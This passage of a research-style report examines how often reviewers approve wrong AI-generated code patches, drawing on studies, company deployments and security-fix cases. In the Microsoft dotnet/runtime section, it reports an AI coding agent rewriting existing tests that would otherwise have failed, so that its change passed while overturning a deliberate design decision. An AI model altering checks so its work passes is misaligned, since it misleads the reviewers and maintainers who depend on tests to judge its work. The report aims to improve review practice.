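Reviewers didn't save any time, even with the complete list of faults, because they still had to check each comment against the code. They weren't more confident in their reviews either.

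The experiment is too small to prove that AI reviews make no difference to finding serious faults. The estimated effect was almost exactly zero, but within the margin of error, AI reviews could halve or double the odds of finding a fault. The developers also reviewed whole programs rather than patches, and GPT-4 is an old model. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT-4 raised only 10% of the quality issues that human reviewers raised in 240 pull requests, although it suggested about 2.4 times as many changes. Current models are much better than GPT-4 at finding bugs.

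Developers with the complete list usually reported every planted fault, so people do pass on what a good AI review contains, and better models would probably improve the final reviews. But if people mostly look where the AI looked, they are likely to miss a wrong patch that the AI passes without comment, and their review then adds little independent checking.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own. They didn't test this, but it takes no extra effort, and it fits with having reviewers write down their own judgment before they open the diff.

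### The evidence reviewers ask for

Respondents to the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough* also reported what usually convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it, answering separately for changes written by people and by AI. About half of them had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

| What convinces the reviewer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
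| Their own reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the author, the prompter or the description | 15.9% | 8.8% |

If part of a change was probably right but they couldn't verify it in time, 43.9% of respondents said they would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the question, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, about 40% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't, and 16% mentioned weak or misleading tests and explanations. One respondent said they trust only code, not LLM-generated evidence.

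People may be less strict in practice than they say they are in surveys. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code led them to accept more wrong revisions.

Still, the answers suggest that a reviewer who wants to reason through the critical cases needs the input, old result and new result for each one, and a command to run them again. A statement that all tests pass provides none of that. Comparison tests produce such a list directly. AI reviewers can too, since 216 of the 232 rejecting reviews in the study by Shen and colleagues included a concrete input and output, or a command and its result. The pull request should also show which cases a person has confirmed.

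### Which checks to run first

The cheapest checks should come first, so that reviewers never have to look at patches that fail them. Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole, and the costs are rough guesses, except for the price of an AI review.

| Order | Check | Cost per patch | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the project's whole test suite on the patch, and the patch's new tests on the old code | Minutes of computer time | Return the patch if the suite fails, or if no new test fails on the old code |
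| 2 | AI review at medium or high effort | 1 to 12 cents | Hold it back until the reviewer has written their own notes, then read the comments as well as the verdict |
| 3 | Compare the patched program with the old one on generated inputs | Computer time, plus a few minutes for each unexplained difference | Ask someone who knows the requirement about every difference that the bug report doesn't explain |
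| 4 | Held-out tests written from the bug report | Half an hour or more of someone's time | Confirm that the failing test checks something the report requires before rejecting the patch |
| 5 | For security flaws, variants of the exploit and tests of normal function | Hours, from someone with the right skills | Reject the patch if any variant of the same flaw still works |

Classifiers aren't in the table because most reviewers get one patch at a time. They become useful if a tool returns dozens of candidate patches for the same bug.

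Reviewers can stop after the second check for a patch to a help page, but they should run the first four on a patch that handles payments. A security patch needs the fifth even if the diff is a single line. Comparison testing takes some work to set up the first time and suits functions that take inputs and return results. For code that mainly communicates over a network or changes a database, going straight to held-out tests may be quicker.

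## Watching merged patches in open-source projects

If a maintainer had merged the patch that emptied Rhino's loop, the first sign of trouble might have come months later, when someone reported a wrong search result. That person probably wouldn't have heard of the patch, and somebody would have had to connect the report to it before anyone knew the approval was a mistake.

A wrong approval can show up in a project's history in several ways. A developer may merge a follow-up fix that repairs the defect, or revert the patch, restoring the old code. The person who reported the original bug may reopen the report because the program still fails. A wrong approval may also go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody has hit the bad input or nobody has traced the failure to the patch.

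Open-source projects make this history public, so researchers can search it across thousands of changes at once. The studies described here count follow-up fixes, later edits and warnings from code-checking tools. None of them reports reverts or reopened bug reports separately.

### How often a fix follows

In September 2026, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made the most direct attempt to count follow-up fixes. They took 6,774 merged pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from 891 projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They compared these with 5,044 merged pull requests by humans. The agents' changes date from late December 2024 to July 2025 and the human ones from January to June 2025. Both sets include all kinds of merged changes, such as new features, documentation and bug fixes.

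For each merged pull request, the researchers looked for a later one that might have repaired it. They counted a later pull request if the same project merged it within 30 days, it was labeled a fix in the dataset, and it changed at least one of the same files. Files that nearly every change touches, such as changelogs, didn't count.

Two changes to the same file may be unrelated, so the researchers then checked whether the later one repaired something the earlier one had introduced. Two researchers labelled 50 pairs using the titles, descriptions, commit messages and diffs, and agreed on 45. The team used a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to label the other 4,716 pairs. To test the model, one researcher labelled 100 new pairs and agreed on 54 of the 60 that the model had labelled as fixes.

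The data covered 4,505 of the agents' pull requests for a full 30 days. Of these, 1,032 (22.9%) had a possible fix and 203 (4.5%) had a verified one. Allowing for the model's errors lowers the verified rate to about 4.1%. The verified rate ranged from 3.2% for Claude Code, which had only 63 pull requests, to 5.5% for Codex.

To compare agents with people, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cut both sets off at the same date, 28 June 2025.

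| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests followed for 30 days | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Possible fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Verified fix | 3.68% (74) | 2.34% (95) |

Projects differ in how carefully they review changes and how quickly they fix problems, so the researchers also compared agents with people within each of the 218 projects that had both, then pooled the results. The odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Because fixes are rare, the ratio of probabilities is almost the same, at 1.59. The table shows about 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged changes for agents than for people.

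Of the verified fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the agent that wrote the original change, 27.4% from people, and the rest from other agents. People made 89.1% of the fixes to human-written changes.

The researchers searched for fixes only among the pull requests in their two sets, and the human set is probably a small sample of what people did in these projects. This weakens the comparison in a way the confidence interval doesn't reflect. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, counted 220,612 closed pull requests in 489 popular Python projects over roughly a year, and the agents they studied had written only 9,428 of them. By comparison, a set of 5,044 human pull requests from popular projects in six months looks very incomplete.

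If human pull requests are missing from the data, fixes to human changes are undercounted more than fixes to agents' changes, because people rarely fixed the agents' work. For example, if the data included every fix by an agent but only half of the fixes by people, adding the missing half would raise the agents' rate from 3.68% to about 4.7% and the human rate from 2.34% to about 4.4%, and the gap would nearly disappear. The researchers applied the same linking rules to both groups, but that doesn't correct for the missing fixes. The estimate of 1.62 is therefore weaker evidence than its interval suggests.

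### Tracing bugs back to the change that caused them

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues worked backward from later bug fixes. They searched the projects' histories for commits (saved changes, one or more of which make up a pull request) whose messages contained words such as "bug", "crash" or "fix". They then ran SZZ, an algorithm that finds which earlier commit wrote the lines a bug fix changed. If that commit belonged to a pull request in the study, they counted the pull request as having introduced a bug.

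They applied this to 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people, all in Python projects and again covering every kind of change. They split each project's period of agent use into four equal parts. In all four, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's had introduced a bug. Only the difference in the last part was statistically significant (p = 0.021), and it was negligible in size.

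This method can search the project's whole history, which the follow-up study could not, but nobody checked the links by hand. A search for "fix" also finds commits that fix typos or formatting. In a well-known older study of programming languages, 36% of the commits that such keywords labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes. SZZ also misses bug fixes that only add lines, for example to handle a forgotten case, because there are no old lines to trace. Patches with missing cases are among the most common wrong patches, so SZZ is likely to miss many of them.

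The agents' share also fell between the second and third parts. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest this may reflect better models and more experienced reviewers. But people had less time to discover bugs in changes merged later, before data collection ended in November 2025, and that alone could produce a fall.

The two studies have opposite results and each has a serious flaw, so they don't establish whether agents' merged changes need more repairs than people's.

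### How long merged code lasts

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines how long merged code lasts before someone edits or deletes it. It follows 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 projects, building on the results of an earlier study of the same lines, *Will It Survive?* (2026). By the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge, later commits had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the humans' lines, with each pull request weighted equally.

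So the agents' code appeared to last a little longer. Rahman and colleagues then repeated the analysis in 88 ways, varying, for example, how they tracked moved lines and whether they compared code only within the same project. For agents that a developer directs, mostly Copilot, the code lasted significantly longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, about as long in 19 and for less time in 1.

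For Devin, which works more independently, whether people modified its code sooner than human code depended on the method. A single pull request contributed 41.7% of all Devin's lines, so anything that happened to it could decide the result. One commit also often changes many lines at once, so a statistical model that treats each line as independent greatly understates the uncertainty. With such a model, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed people modifying Devin's code sooner. When the model allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 did. Within projects, none of the 22 comparisons showed a difference, but with only 31 projects to compare, a difference would have had to be about threefold to be detectable.

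Survival is a poor measure of correctness, because a wrong line can last for years unnoticed and a correct one may be deleted when the project drops a feature. After correcting for labelling errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four commits modifying the code repaired a defect, for both agent and human code. Reverts and ordinary clean-up would both appear in these data as deleted lines or files.

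Even the one-in-four figure depends on how researchers define a repair. In one project, a commit with the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed 128 lines that Devin had written. A keyword rule counts these as 128 repaired lines, but the commit only changed their formatting. Two of three language models classified the commit correctly.

This problem affects one of the stronger claims against agents' code. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Xia and Miller that followed lines of code in 182 projects. It found that later commits removed or changed agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines, but did so to fix a defect at 1.49 times the human rate. When Rahman and colleagues applied that design to their own data, the ratio was 0.68 when they used keywords first to identify fixes and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither result was statistically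 significant.

The survival data also give reason to doubt that agents repair most of their own work. People made 87.7% of the commits that modified agents' code. Agents made 13.3% of the follow-up pull requests within 30 days for code from the directed agents, and 25.5% for Devin's code. Rahman and colleagues think the 69.6% in the follow-up study is higher mainly because it covers only verified fixes, while they counted all later work. The incomplete set of human pull requests may be another reason.

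### Bug fixes on their own

All of these results mix bug fixes with other changes, but Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) studied only fixes in *Beyond Bug Fixes*. They examined 1,210 agent-written pull requests merged into 206 Python projects. For each one, they ran SonarQube, which checks source code for known bad patterns without executing it, on the code just before and after the merge and counted the new problems.

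By the study's per-agent counts, 190 of the 1,210 fixes (15.7%) introduced at least one new problem. Of the 1,190 problems in total, 1,059 were what SonarQube calls code smells, such as repeated text or functions that are hard to follow. One pull request by Cursor had 233 problems. SonarQube classed 48 problems as bugs and put 41 of those in its most severe category. Nearly half of the bugs were function calls with the wrong number of arguments, which in Python usually crash the program when it reaches the call.

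At most 4% of the fixes contained one of the 48 bugs, even if each bug was in a different pull request. That doesn't tell us how many fixes were wrong, because SonarQube misses many kinds of mistake. It can detect a call with too many arguments, which is a mistake in any program, but not that the condition in Nopol's patch for Chart-17 makes no sense in that program. Most overfitting patches have mistakes like Nopol's. Cynthia and colleagues also had no human fixes to compare with, so we can't tell from the 15.7% whether agents do worse than people.

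| Study | Changes covered | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | All kinds | Verified fixes within 30 days | 3.68% for agents, 2.34% for people |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | All kinds, Python only | Later bug fixes that trace back to the change | Similar or slightly lower for agents |
| Rahman and colleagues | All kinds | Later edits to the added lines | Directed agents' code lasts as long as human code or longer; Devin's unclear |
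| Cynthia and colleagues | Bug fixes only, Python only | New SonarQube problems | 15.7% for agents, no figure for people |

None of the four papers reports how often an agent's merged bug fix needed another fix, which is what someone reviewing a repair would most like to know.

### Why these are not false acceptance rates

The 4.5% is a share of the merged changes, so it is not a false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that reviewers approve. To calculate that rate, we would also need to know how many wrong patches reviewers rejected.

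Merge records don't give that number, because tests stop some wrong patches from being merged and projects close many correct ones for other reasons. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) read 326 of the agents' bug-fix pull requests that projects had closed without merging. The fix was incorrect or incomplete in 15.3% and failed tests in 18.1%, and in 22.1% someone else had already solved the problem. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) looked at all kinds of change. They attributed only 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent and could find no reason for a third of them.

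The false acceptance rate can't be calculated from the 4.5% because nobody knows how many of the patches that agents submit are wrong. Projects had merged 65.0% of the 8,106 agent bug fixes that Alam and colleagues counted. At that rate, they would merge roughly 650 of every 1,000 fixes submitted. If 4.5% of the merged fixes are wrong, reviewers have approved at least 29 wrong patches. If every possible fix in the follow-up study had been a real one, 22.9% of the merged patches would be wrong, or 149. The false acceptance rate is either number divided by the number of wrong patches among the 1,000.

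| Wrong patches among 1,000 submitted | Rate if 29 were merged | Rate if 149 were merged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15% | 74% |
| 300 | 10% | 50% |
| 500 | 6% | 30% |

Assuming 300 wrong patches, in line with the earlier starting guess of 30%, the false acceptance rate is at least 10%. The 50% in the same row is not an upper limit, because reviewers may have merged other wrong patches that nobody has found. The calculation also uses a rate for all kinds of changes, not just bug fixes, for lack of a better figure.

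The true rate is probably well above the minimum, mainly because some errors go undetected. These studies count a change as wrong only if someone noticed a problem and repaired it in a way that the researchers could link to the change. After 30 days, the official security fixes with gaps that took developers years to close would all have counted as successes. Even visible problems can go unfixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which 22.7% of the problems that code-checking tools found in agents' changes were still in the latest version of the project.

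The follow-up study also missed repairs that it couldn't link to the original patch because they were in a different file, were part of a new feature, or took longer than 30 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues therefore treat their verified rates as minimums.

According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merge 84% of agents' documentation changes but only 64% of their bug fixes and 55% of their performance improvements. Merged changes are therefore skewed towards those that can hardly break a program, and the 4.5% probably understates how often a merged bug fix is wrong. If agents get more of the easy work than people do, the comparison with people also makes them look better than they are.

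Reviewers don't examine every change equally closely, and many pull requests by agents have no recorded review. Peralta and colleagues read the records of 364 merged agent pull requests. In 288 of them (79.1%), nobody had visibly asked for a revision or edited the code before the merge. Reviewers visibly intervened in 29 of the 49 pull requests by Copilot but only 1 of the 167 by Codex. In the follow-up study, Codex had a higher rate of verified fixes than Copilot (5.5% against 3.5%). Lighter review may be part of the reason, but people also use the two agents for different work in different projects.

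How much attention code gets after a merge can also distort the rate of follow-up fixes. A wrong change to code that thousands of people use every day will soon get a fix, while the same mistake in a rarely used option may never get one. A project that distrusts agents and watches their changes closely will also find more errors. A low rate can therefore mean that the patches were good, that reviewers caught the bad ones before merging, or that nobody noticed the errors.

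### What to watch after a merge, and for how long

For agents and people alike, half of the follow-up fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so that is the best time to watch a merged patch closely. Whoever approved the patch should read new bug reports and crash logs for the part of the program it changed, and should ask the person who reported the original bug to try the new version. If that person doesn't reply, the bug report should stay marked as unconfirmed, because they may not have tried it.

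If someone changes the same code again in that week, the change may be the next planned step rather than a repair, so it is worth reading before calling the approval a mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that Devin's later edits to its own code came a median of 2.8 days after the merge, compared with 42 days for Copilot. They read 20 of these edits from each agent. Fourteen of Devin's and six of Copilot's belonged to the same piece of work as the original change, for example because a developer had split one job into several pull requests.

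A month is too short a time to watch merged patches. If half of the 4.5% came in the first week, the other half came over the next 23 days, at about a tenth of a percentage point a day. Two more months at that pace would add about 6 points, more than the first month's total. The pace probably slows down, but the follow-up study didn't measure how quickly. In the survival data, 8 to 12% of lines had changed after two weeks and around 30% by the end of 2025, so a good deal of the work on merged code comes well after the first month.

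A reasonable plan is to watch actively for a week, check again after a month, and keep tracing new bugs back to merged patches for at least six months. This plan is inferred from these figures, and researchers have not tested it. Tracing takes little effort if developers do it whenever they fix a bug. They can run `git blame`, which shows the commit that last changed each line, on the lines they are about to repair. If the repair only adds lines, an automatic search finds nothing, so they should run the command on the lines around the gap. They can then write the number of the earlier pull request in the description of the new one. A revert's description should name the patch it undoes and give the reason, because projects also revert correct changes, for instance when a release is close.

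Teams that can't watch every merged patch should start with those that took the most commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that few things visible at the time of the merge, other than the number of commits, predicted a later fix. Within the same project, and for changes to a similar number of files, a pull request with about ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix. If the usual chance is 4.5%, that raises it to about 22%.

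Heavily reviewed patches are worth watching too. Within a project, pull requests with ten times as much review activity had 2.4 times the odds of a later fix, probably because difficult changes attract more comments and go wrong more often. Time spent under review made no clear difference.

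## Company deployments and patches for security flaws

A public project's history shows which patches the project merged, but rarely how many a repair tool generated or how many of those a reviewer looked at. A company that runs its own tool can count both. But most companies publish figures only up to the point when an engineer accepts a patch. If engineers accept 60% of a tool's patches, some of that 60% may still be wrong. To learn how many, the company has to track patches after merging them, and few companies have published such counts.

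### Facebook's first repair tools

In 2018 Facebook began testing SapFix, a tool that wrote patches for bugs that another tool, Sapienz, found in the company's Android apps. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, engineers decided whether to deploy each fix, and some accepted patches had already gone into production.

Eladawy and colleagues cite figures from Facebook's later publications, in which developers judged 48% of SapFix's patches correct but changed half of those by hand. Developers were therefore satisfied with only about a quarter of the patches as written. An edit may correct a mistake or only rename a variable, so the edited patches weren't necessarily wrong.

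Between 12% and 91% of the patches from Getafix, another Facebook repair tool, were identical to the fix a person wrote, depending on the kind of bug. The patches that differed weren't necessarily wrong. But with a range that wide, a reviewer can't learn much about a particular patch from a single acceptance rate for the whole tool. Separate figures for each kind of bug would be more useful.

Eladawy and colleagues add that the tools may have sped up repairs partly by drawing developers' attention to the bugs. Developers fixed about three quarters of the bugs that Sapienz reported, while Facebook was still using SapFix on a much smaller scale, so they would have fixed many of these bugs without a suggested patch.

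Companies have mostly used repair tools on bugs reported by other software. One reason is that test-based tools need a failing test to start from. Eladawy and colleagues cite a study in which about 90% of industrial bugs had no such test until a person had fixed them.

### Google's agents

*Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) describes how Google first tested a repair agent, Passerine, on old bugs. Passerine made 20 attempts at each bug and produced at least one patch that passed the tests for 73% of the bugs reported by software and 25.6% of those reported by people. The researchers then read the patches and found a valid one, equivalent to the developers' fix, for only 43% and 17.9% of the bugs, respectively. So among bugs with a passing patch, about four in ten of the software-reported ones and three in ten of the human-reported ones had no valid patch. A reviewer who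 saw one randomly chosen passing patch per bug would probably see a larger share of wrong patches, because a bug with a valid patch can have wrong ones too.

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a live deployment on 198 Java bugs in which a program crashed because an object was missing. The agent made up to five attempts at each bug. Automatic checks and a language model filtered the patches, and a majority vote chose one of those left. A code owner, an engineer responsible for that part of the code, then reviewed the chosen patch, which went into Google's code if the owner accepted it.

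The researchers used these bugs to compare filters. When they kept every patch that built and passed the tests, 38% were acceptable. When they kept only the tenth of patches that the model was most confident about, 62% were acceptable, but fewer bugs got a patch. "Acceptable" means that a code owner accepted the patch or, if no owner had reviewed it, that one of the researchers judged it correct, so a wrong patch that an owner mistakenly accepted counts as acceptable.

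The researchers applied a stricter standard to 50 bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that watch a running program for memory errors and similar faults, by comparing every patch with the known fix. All these patches passed a test that reproduced the bug, but on average only half were correct. Memory errors are a common cause of security flaws, so this is probably the most useful Google figure for someone reviewing a security patch.

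The filters also couldn't remove most of the wrong patches without leaving most of the bugs with no patch. On 174 bugs that people had reported, 11% of the agent's attempts passed a hidden test. One model predicted from each bug report whether the agent could fix the bug, and a second model judged the patches. At the strictest setting, only 12 of the 174 bugs still had a patch, and 53% of those patches passed the hidden test, so a reviewer would still see almost as many wrong patches as right ones. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer agents probably do better.

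### Meta's agent for failing tests

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) is Meta's report on an agent that repairs code after a test starts to fail. From February to April 2025, the agent published 1,589 patches. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and landed (merged) 405, which is 25.5% of the published patches and 31.5% of the reviewed ones. A patch counts as reviewed if an engineer commented on it, accepted it or asked for changes, so a one-word comment is enough.

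Not all of the other 1,184 patches were wrong. The researchers read 100 of the engineers' comments, and in 47 of them the engineer said that someone had already fixed the test or that it was flaky. Another 304 patches never got a review. Six comments were about the difficulty of finding a suitable reviewer. One engineer wrote that they had no context on the change and probably couldn't review it.

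Not all the landed patches were correct either. Engineers sometimes landed a fix they knew wasn't ideal because it improved on the current code. Reviewers did catch some dangerous patches, including one that would have removed a setting that a running program still used. Eleven of the 100 comments described this kind of mistake, where the change made sense on its own but not in the system where the code runs, and the agent's tests couldn't detect it.

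Before an engineer saw a patch, it had to pass the failing test, Meta's wider automatic tests and a language model acting as a judge. Maddila and colleagues tested the judge on 244 of the agent's patches, of which engineers had labelled 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. They report a precision of 0.867, which, according to the counts in the text, is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified (72 of 83). The judge rejected only 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and passed the other 115, along with 46 acceptable ones, so 71% of the patches it passed were unacceptable to the engineers.

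After a patch lands, Meta's system automatically closes the task if the original test passes on the main code. An overfitting patch also passes that test, so its task closes too. Meta's four production measures are the number of patches published, the share reviewed, the share landed and the number landed. None of them changes if engineers later revert a landed patch.

Meta set up incentives for reviewing AI-generated code to get more patches reviewed. It also rewrote the patches' titles and descriptions to make the agent's reasoning easier to follow. Clearer descriptions probably help, but rewarding people for reviewing more patches could also encourage them to approve patches quickly. Meta's figures can't show whether this happened, because the share of patches landed would rise either way.

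### Reverts at Microsoft

Microsoft counted reverts in a report on GitHub Copilot's coding agent in dotnet/runtime, the open-source project that contains the core of .NET, which many of Microsoft's own services run on. From May 2025 to March 2026, maintainers asked the agent for 878 pull requests. By the end of the period, they had merged 535 and closed 253, and 90 were still open. Maintainers later reverted 3 of the 535 (0.6%), compared with 33 of the 4,251 other pull requests merged in the same period (0.8%).

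Microsoft says that the difference isn't statistically meaningful and that the count shows no red flags. That is fair, but with only three reverts, the agent's true revert rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.6%, and 1.6% is twice the rate for the other pull requests. The agent had opened 518 of the 878 pull requests since the start of January, so many of the merged ones had been in the codebase for less than three months. Microsoft also looked for reverts by searching titles for the word "revert", which misses any that developers described differently.

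The larger problem is that developers often repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. In the follow-up study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, about eight times the revert rate at Microsoft. The projects differ, so the gap isn't an estimate of what Microsoft missed. But a revert rate is best read as the share of changes that were bad enough, and noticed soon enough, to undo completely.

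The table shows what each company counted. Many of the Microsoft pull requests added tests or features, while the other rows cover only bug fixes.

| Deployment | Size | Accepted | Do the figures include later reverts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SapFix at Facebook | Shares only | 48% judged correct, half of those then changed | No |
| Google, missing-object bugs | 198 bugs | 38% with tests alone, 62% with the strictest filter | No |
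| Meta, failing tests | 1,589 patches | 405 (25.5%) | No |
| Microsoft, dotnet/runtime | 878 pull requests | 535 (61%, or 68% of those decided) | Yes, 3 |

Microsoft's report also describes a pull request for an issue that proposed making the regular expression engine reject patterns such as `^*`, where a repeat sign follows a marker for the start of the text. The agent made the change with small, clean edits and altered the existing tests that would otherwise have failed. When the reviewer looked at those tests, he realised that they recorded a deliberate decision to allow such patterns, and he closed both the pull request and the issue.

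With the new tests, every test passed and the patch made the change requested in the issue. The evidence that the patch was wrong was in the test code that the agent had removed or rewritten. Reviewers should therefore read changes to existing tests before the rest of a patch, and ask why each old test required the result it did.

That reviewer had assigned more than 20 issues to the agent from his phone in about an hour, and had reviewed 22 pull requests by the evening. One pull request fixed a subtle bug in a part of the engine he knew less well, and he reviewed the one-line change and its tests in five minutes. He describes it as a success, and it may well have been, but a reviewer has the least to compare a patch with when the diff is short and the code is unfamiliar.

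### A wrong line in the Linux kernel

Companies rarely publish the details of a bad approval, but the Linux kernel community discussed one in public. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) reports a talk in which kernel developer Sasha Levin described a patch in Linux 6.15 that a language model had written entirely, including its description. Levin had reviewed and tested the patch and submitted it under his own name.

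The patch moved some of the kernel's tracing code, which records events as the kernel runs, to a standard way of setting up a hash table (a structure for fast lookups), rather than fixing a bug.

The line that creates the table used to end with `__read_mostly`, an attribute that can make the kernel slightly faster by grouping the table in memory with other data that the kernel often reads and rarely changes. The model's new line creates the same table with the macro `DEFINE_HASHTABLE` (a macro is shorthand for a longer piece of code) and drops the attribute without explanation. Another kernel macro, `DEFINE_READ_MOSTLY_HASHTABLE`, would have kept it.

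Two experts approved the patch without noticing the missing attribute. One was Levin, who wrote the standard hash table code that the patch uses and presented the patch's code in his talk as correct and efficient. The other was the maintainer who merged the patch, who comments on the article as nevets. He writes that he missed the omission because he thought Levin had written the code and wouldn't have removed the attribute lightly without mentioning it. On the day the article appeared, a reader pointed out the missing attribute in the comments and asked Levin to send a fix.

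The mistake was minor. The kernel behaves the same with or without the attribute, so no ordinary test would have caught it, and nevets doubts that speed matters much for this table. He objected more strongly to finding out from a news article that a model had written the patch. It had looked to him like the output of a script, and he had thought of asking. He says he would have examined the patch more closely and caught the error if he had known a model wrote it.

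Levin replied that kernel developers had been submitting tool-generated patches for over a decade. Nevets answered that they nearly always say so, and that he includes the script itself so others can check it. Nevets was writing after someone had pointed out the mistake, so we can't know whether he would really have found it. But his account fits the experiment in which reviewers rated the same code higher under a senior colleague's name. He was relying on what he knew about Levin, which didn't apply to code Levin hadn't written.

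In August 2026, gregkh, who maintains the kernel's `drivers/staging` area, announced that he would no longer accept patches there that a language model had written or helped to write. He made an exception for security fixes that the submitter can prove work by testing them on the actual hardware. Like any separate standard for machine-written patches, this rule depends on submitters honestly disclosing that they used a model. One person who replied asked what would stop people from trying to get such patches accepted until they caught him off guard.

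### When a flaw is marked closed but stays open

Google DeepMind's agent CodeMender repairs security flaws in open-source projects. In October 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that its researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project, whose maintainers then decided whether to accept it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the company as saying that projects had accepted 72 of the fixes in six months. This count doesn't measure whether an attacker can still reach some of those flaws another way.

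Google Cloud now offers customers CodeMender, which supplies tested fixes and working exploits that show a flaw is real. Google promises that it will remove the delays caused by manual verification and patching while "keeping developers in the loop". Both Google's researchers and the projects' maintainers read each of the open-source patches, but a customer may have only one developer to review a patch.

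A wrong fix for an ordinary bug usually gets noticed because people keep running into the bug and reporting it. A wrong fix for a security flaw can go unnoticed until someone exploits the flaw. Once the project announces a fixed version, administrators install it and mark the flaw as fixed, and scanners that compare version numbers stop warning about it, even if the fix is wrong. Attackers can also read the patch to find the weak code. The error can last for years, as it did in plexus-utils.

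Well-documented cases in which a maintainer approved a machine-written security fix that later proved wrong are hard to find, partly because few projects record whether a model wrote a patch. A recent Linux case, in which the patch isn't known to be machine-written, shows the harm a wrong fix can do regardless of who or what wrote it.

In May 2026, kernel developers fixed CVE-2026-43284, part of a chain of flaws known as Dirty Frag. According to *Fragment Amnesia*, an analysis by the security company Antiy, a maintainer of the affected networking code saw the patch through review. It reached the main kernel on 8 May, and the community believed that Dirty Frag was fully blocked. On 13 May the security researcher William Bowling disclosed a new flaw, Fragnesia, along with a patch. The flaw lets a person with an ordinary account on the machine gain higher privileges.

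The Dirty Frag patch made Fragnesia possible. *Re: Linux kernel LPE* (Schaumann, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Hyunwoo Kim's explanation that the patch accidentally activated the new path. Kim estimates that the kernel was exposed for about nine days, counting from 5 May, the date on the patch. Counting from when the patch reached the main kernel, the exposure lasted five or six days. Administrators who installed the Dirty Frag fix immediately therefore replaced one serious flaw with another, and were exposed to the new one for longer than those who installed the fix later.

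Fragnesia also got its own number, CVE-2026-46300, so an organisation that tracks only the original number will see the flaw as fixed and have no reason to look again. A team that finds a gap in an earlier fix should link the two entries and tell everyone who installed the first fix, because those people think they are safe.

The developers repaired Fragnesia with a second patch. Reverting the first one would have reopened Dirty Frag. A partial security fix is usually better than none, so a low revert rate is even weaker evidence that the patches are correct for security patches than for other changes.

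A security fix can also make a nearby flaw harder to find. Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll* describes two flaws in epoll, a part of the Linux kernel that lets programs monitor many files and network connections. A 2023 code change introduced both flaws, each of which let two operations interfere with each other if they ran at almost the same moment. Anthropic's model Mythos found one, and developers patched it. A researcher, Jaeyoung Chung, later found the other, which let any local user take full control of the machine.

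Chung suggests two reasons why the model missed it. The interfering operations overlap for only about six machine instructions, which makes the sequence hard to imagine even with the code in view. And once developers had patched the first flaw, the second usually no longer set off KASAN, the kernel's memory error detector. If he is right about KASAN, the first patch removed a warning that might have led someone to the second flaw, even though the patch itself may have been correct. The absence of detector errors after a security patch is therefore weaker evidence that the code is safe than it seems, and someone should also read the surrounding code for the same kind of mistake.

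### Closing a security report

When teams merge a security patch, they confuse the decision to release it with the decision to call the flaw fixed. If attackers are already using an exploit, a patch that blocks it is worth releasing quickly, even if nobody has had time to look for other ways to exploit the flaw. The team can publish it as a partial fix and leave the bug report open.

A team should close a vulnerability report only when someone other than the patch's author has tried variants of the exploit and found none that work. The closing note should describe what the patch blocks, for example "file names that lead outside the chosen folder", and list the variants the tester tried, so that the next investigator has something to check.

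The note should also name the model or tool that wrote the patch. If the team finds a gap in one of its patches, they can then look up the others, without relying on people's memory of who used which tool, and test them for the same mistake.

These steps follow from the cases above, but no company has published a test of them. A team with many security reports won't have time to take every step for each one. Reports on code that outsiders can reach over a network, and those on flaws that attackers are already using, are the ones to keep open longest.

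## Measuring wrong approvals in your own team

Published false acceptance rates come from other people's reviewers, code and tools, so they don't measure how often a team's own reviewers approve wrong patches. A team can measure this by running a seeded audit, which mixes patches already known to be right or wrong into normal review, or by rechecking a random sample of past decisions.

### Figures that most teams already have

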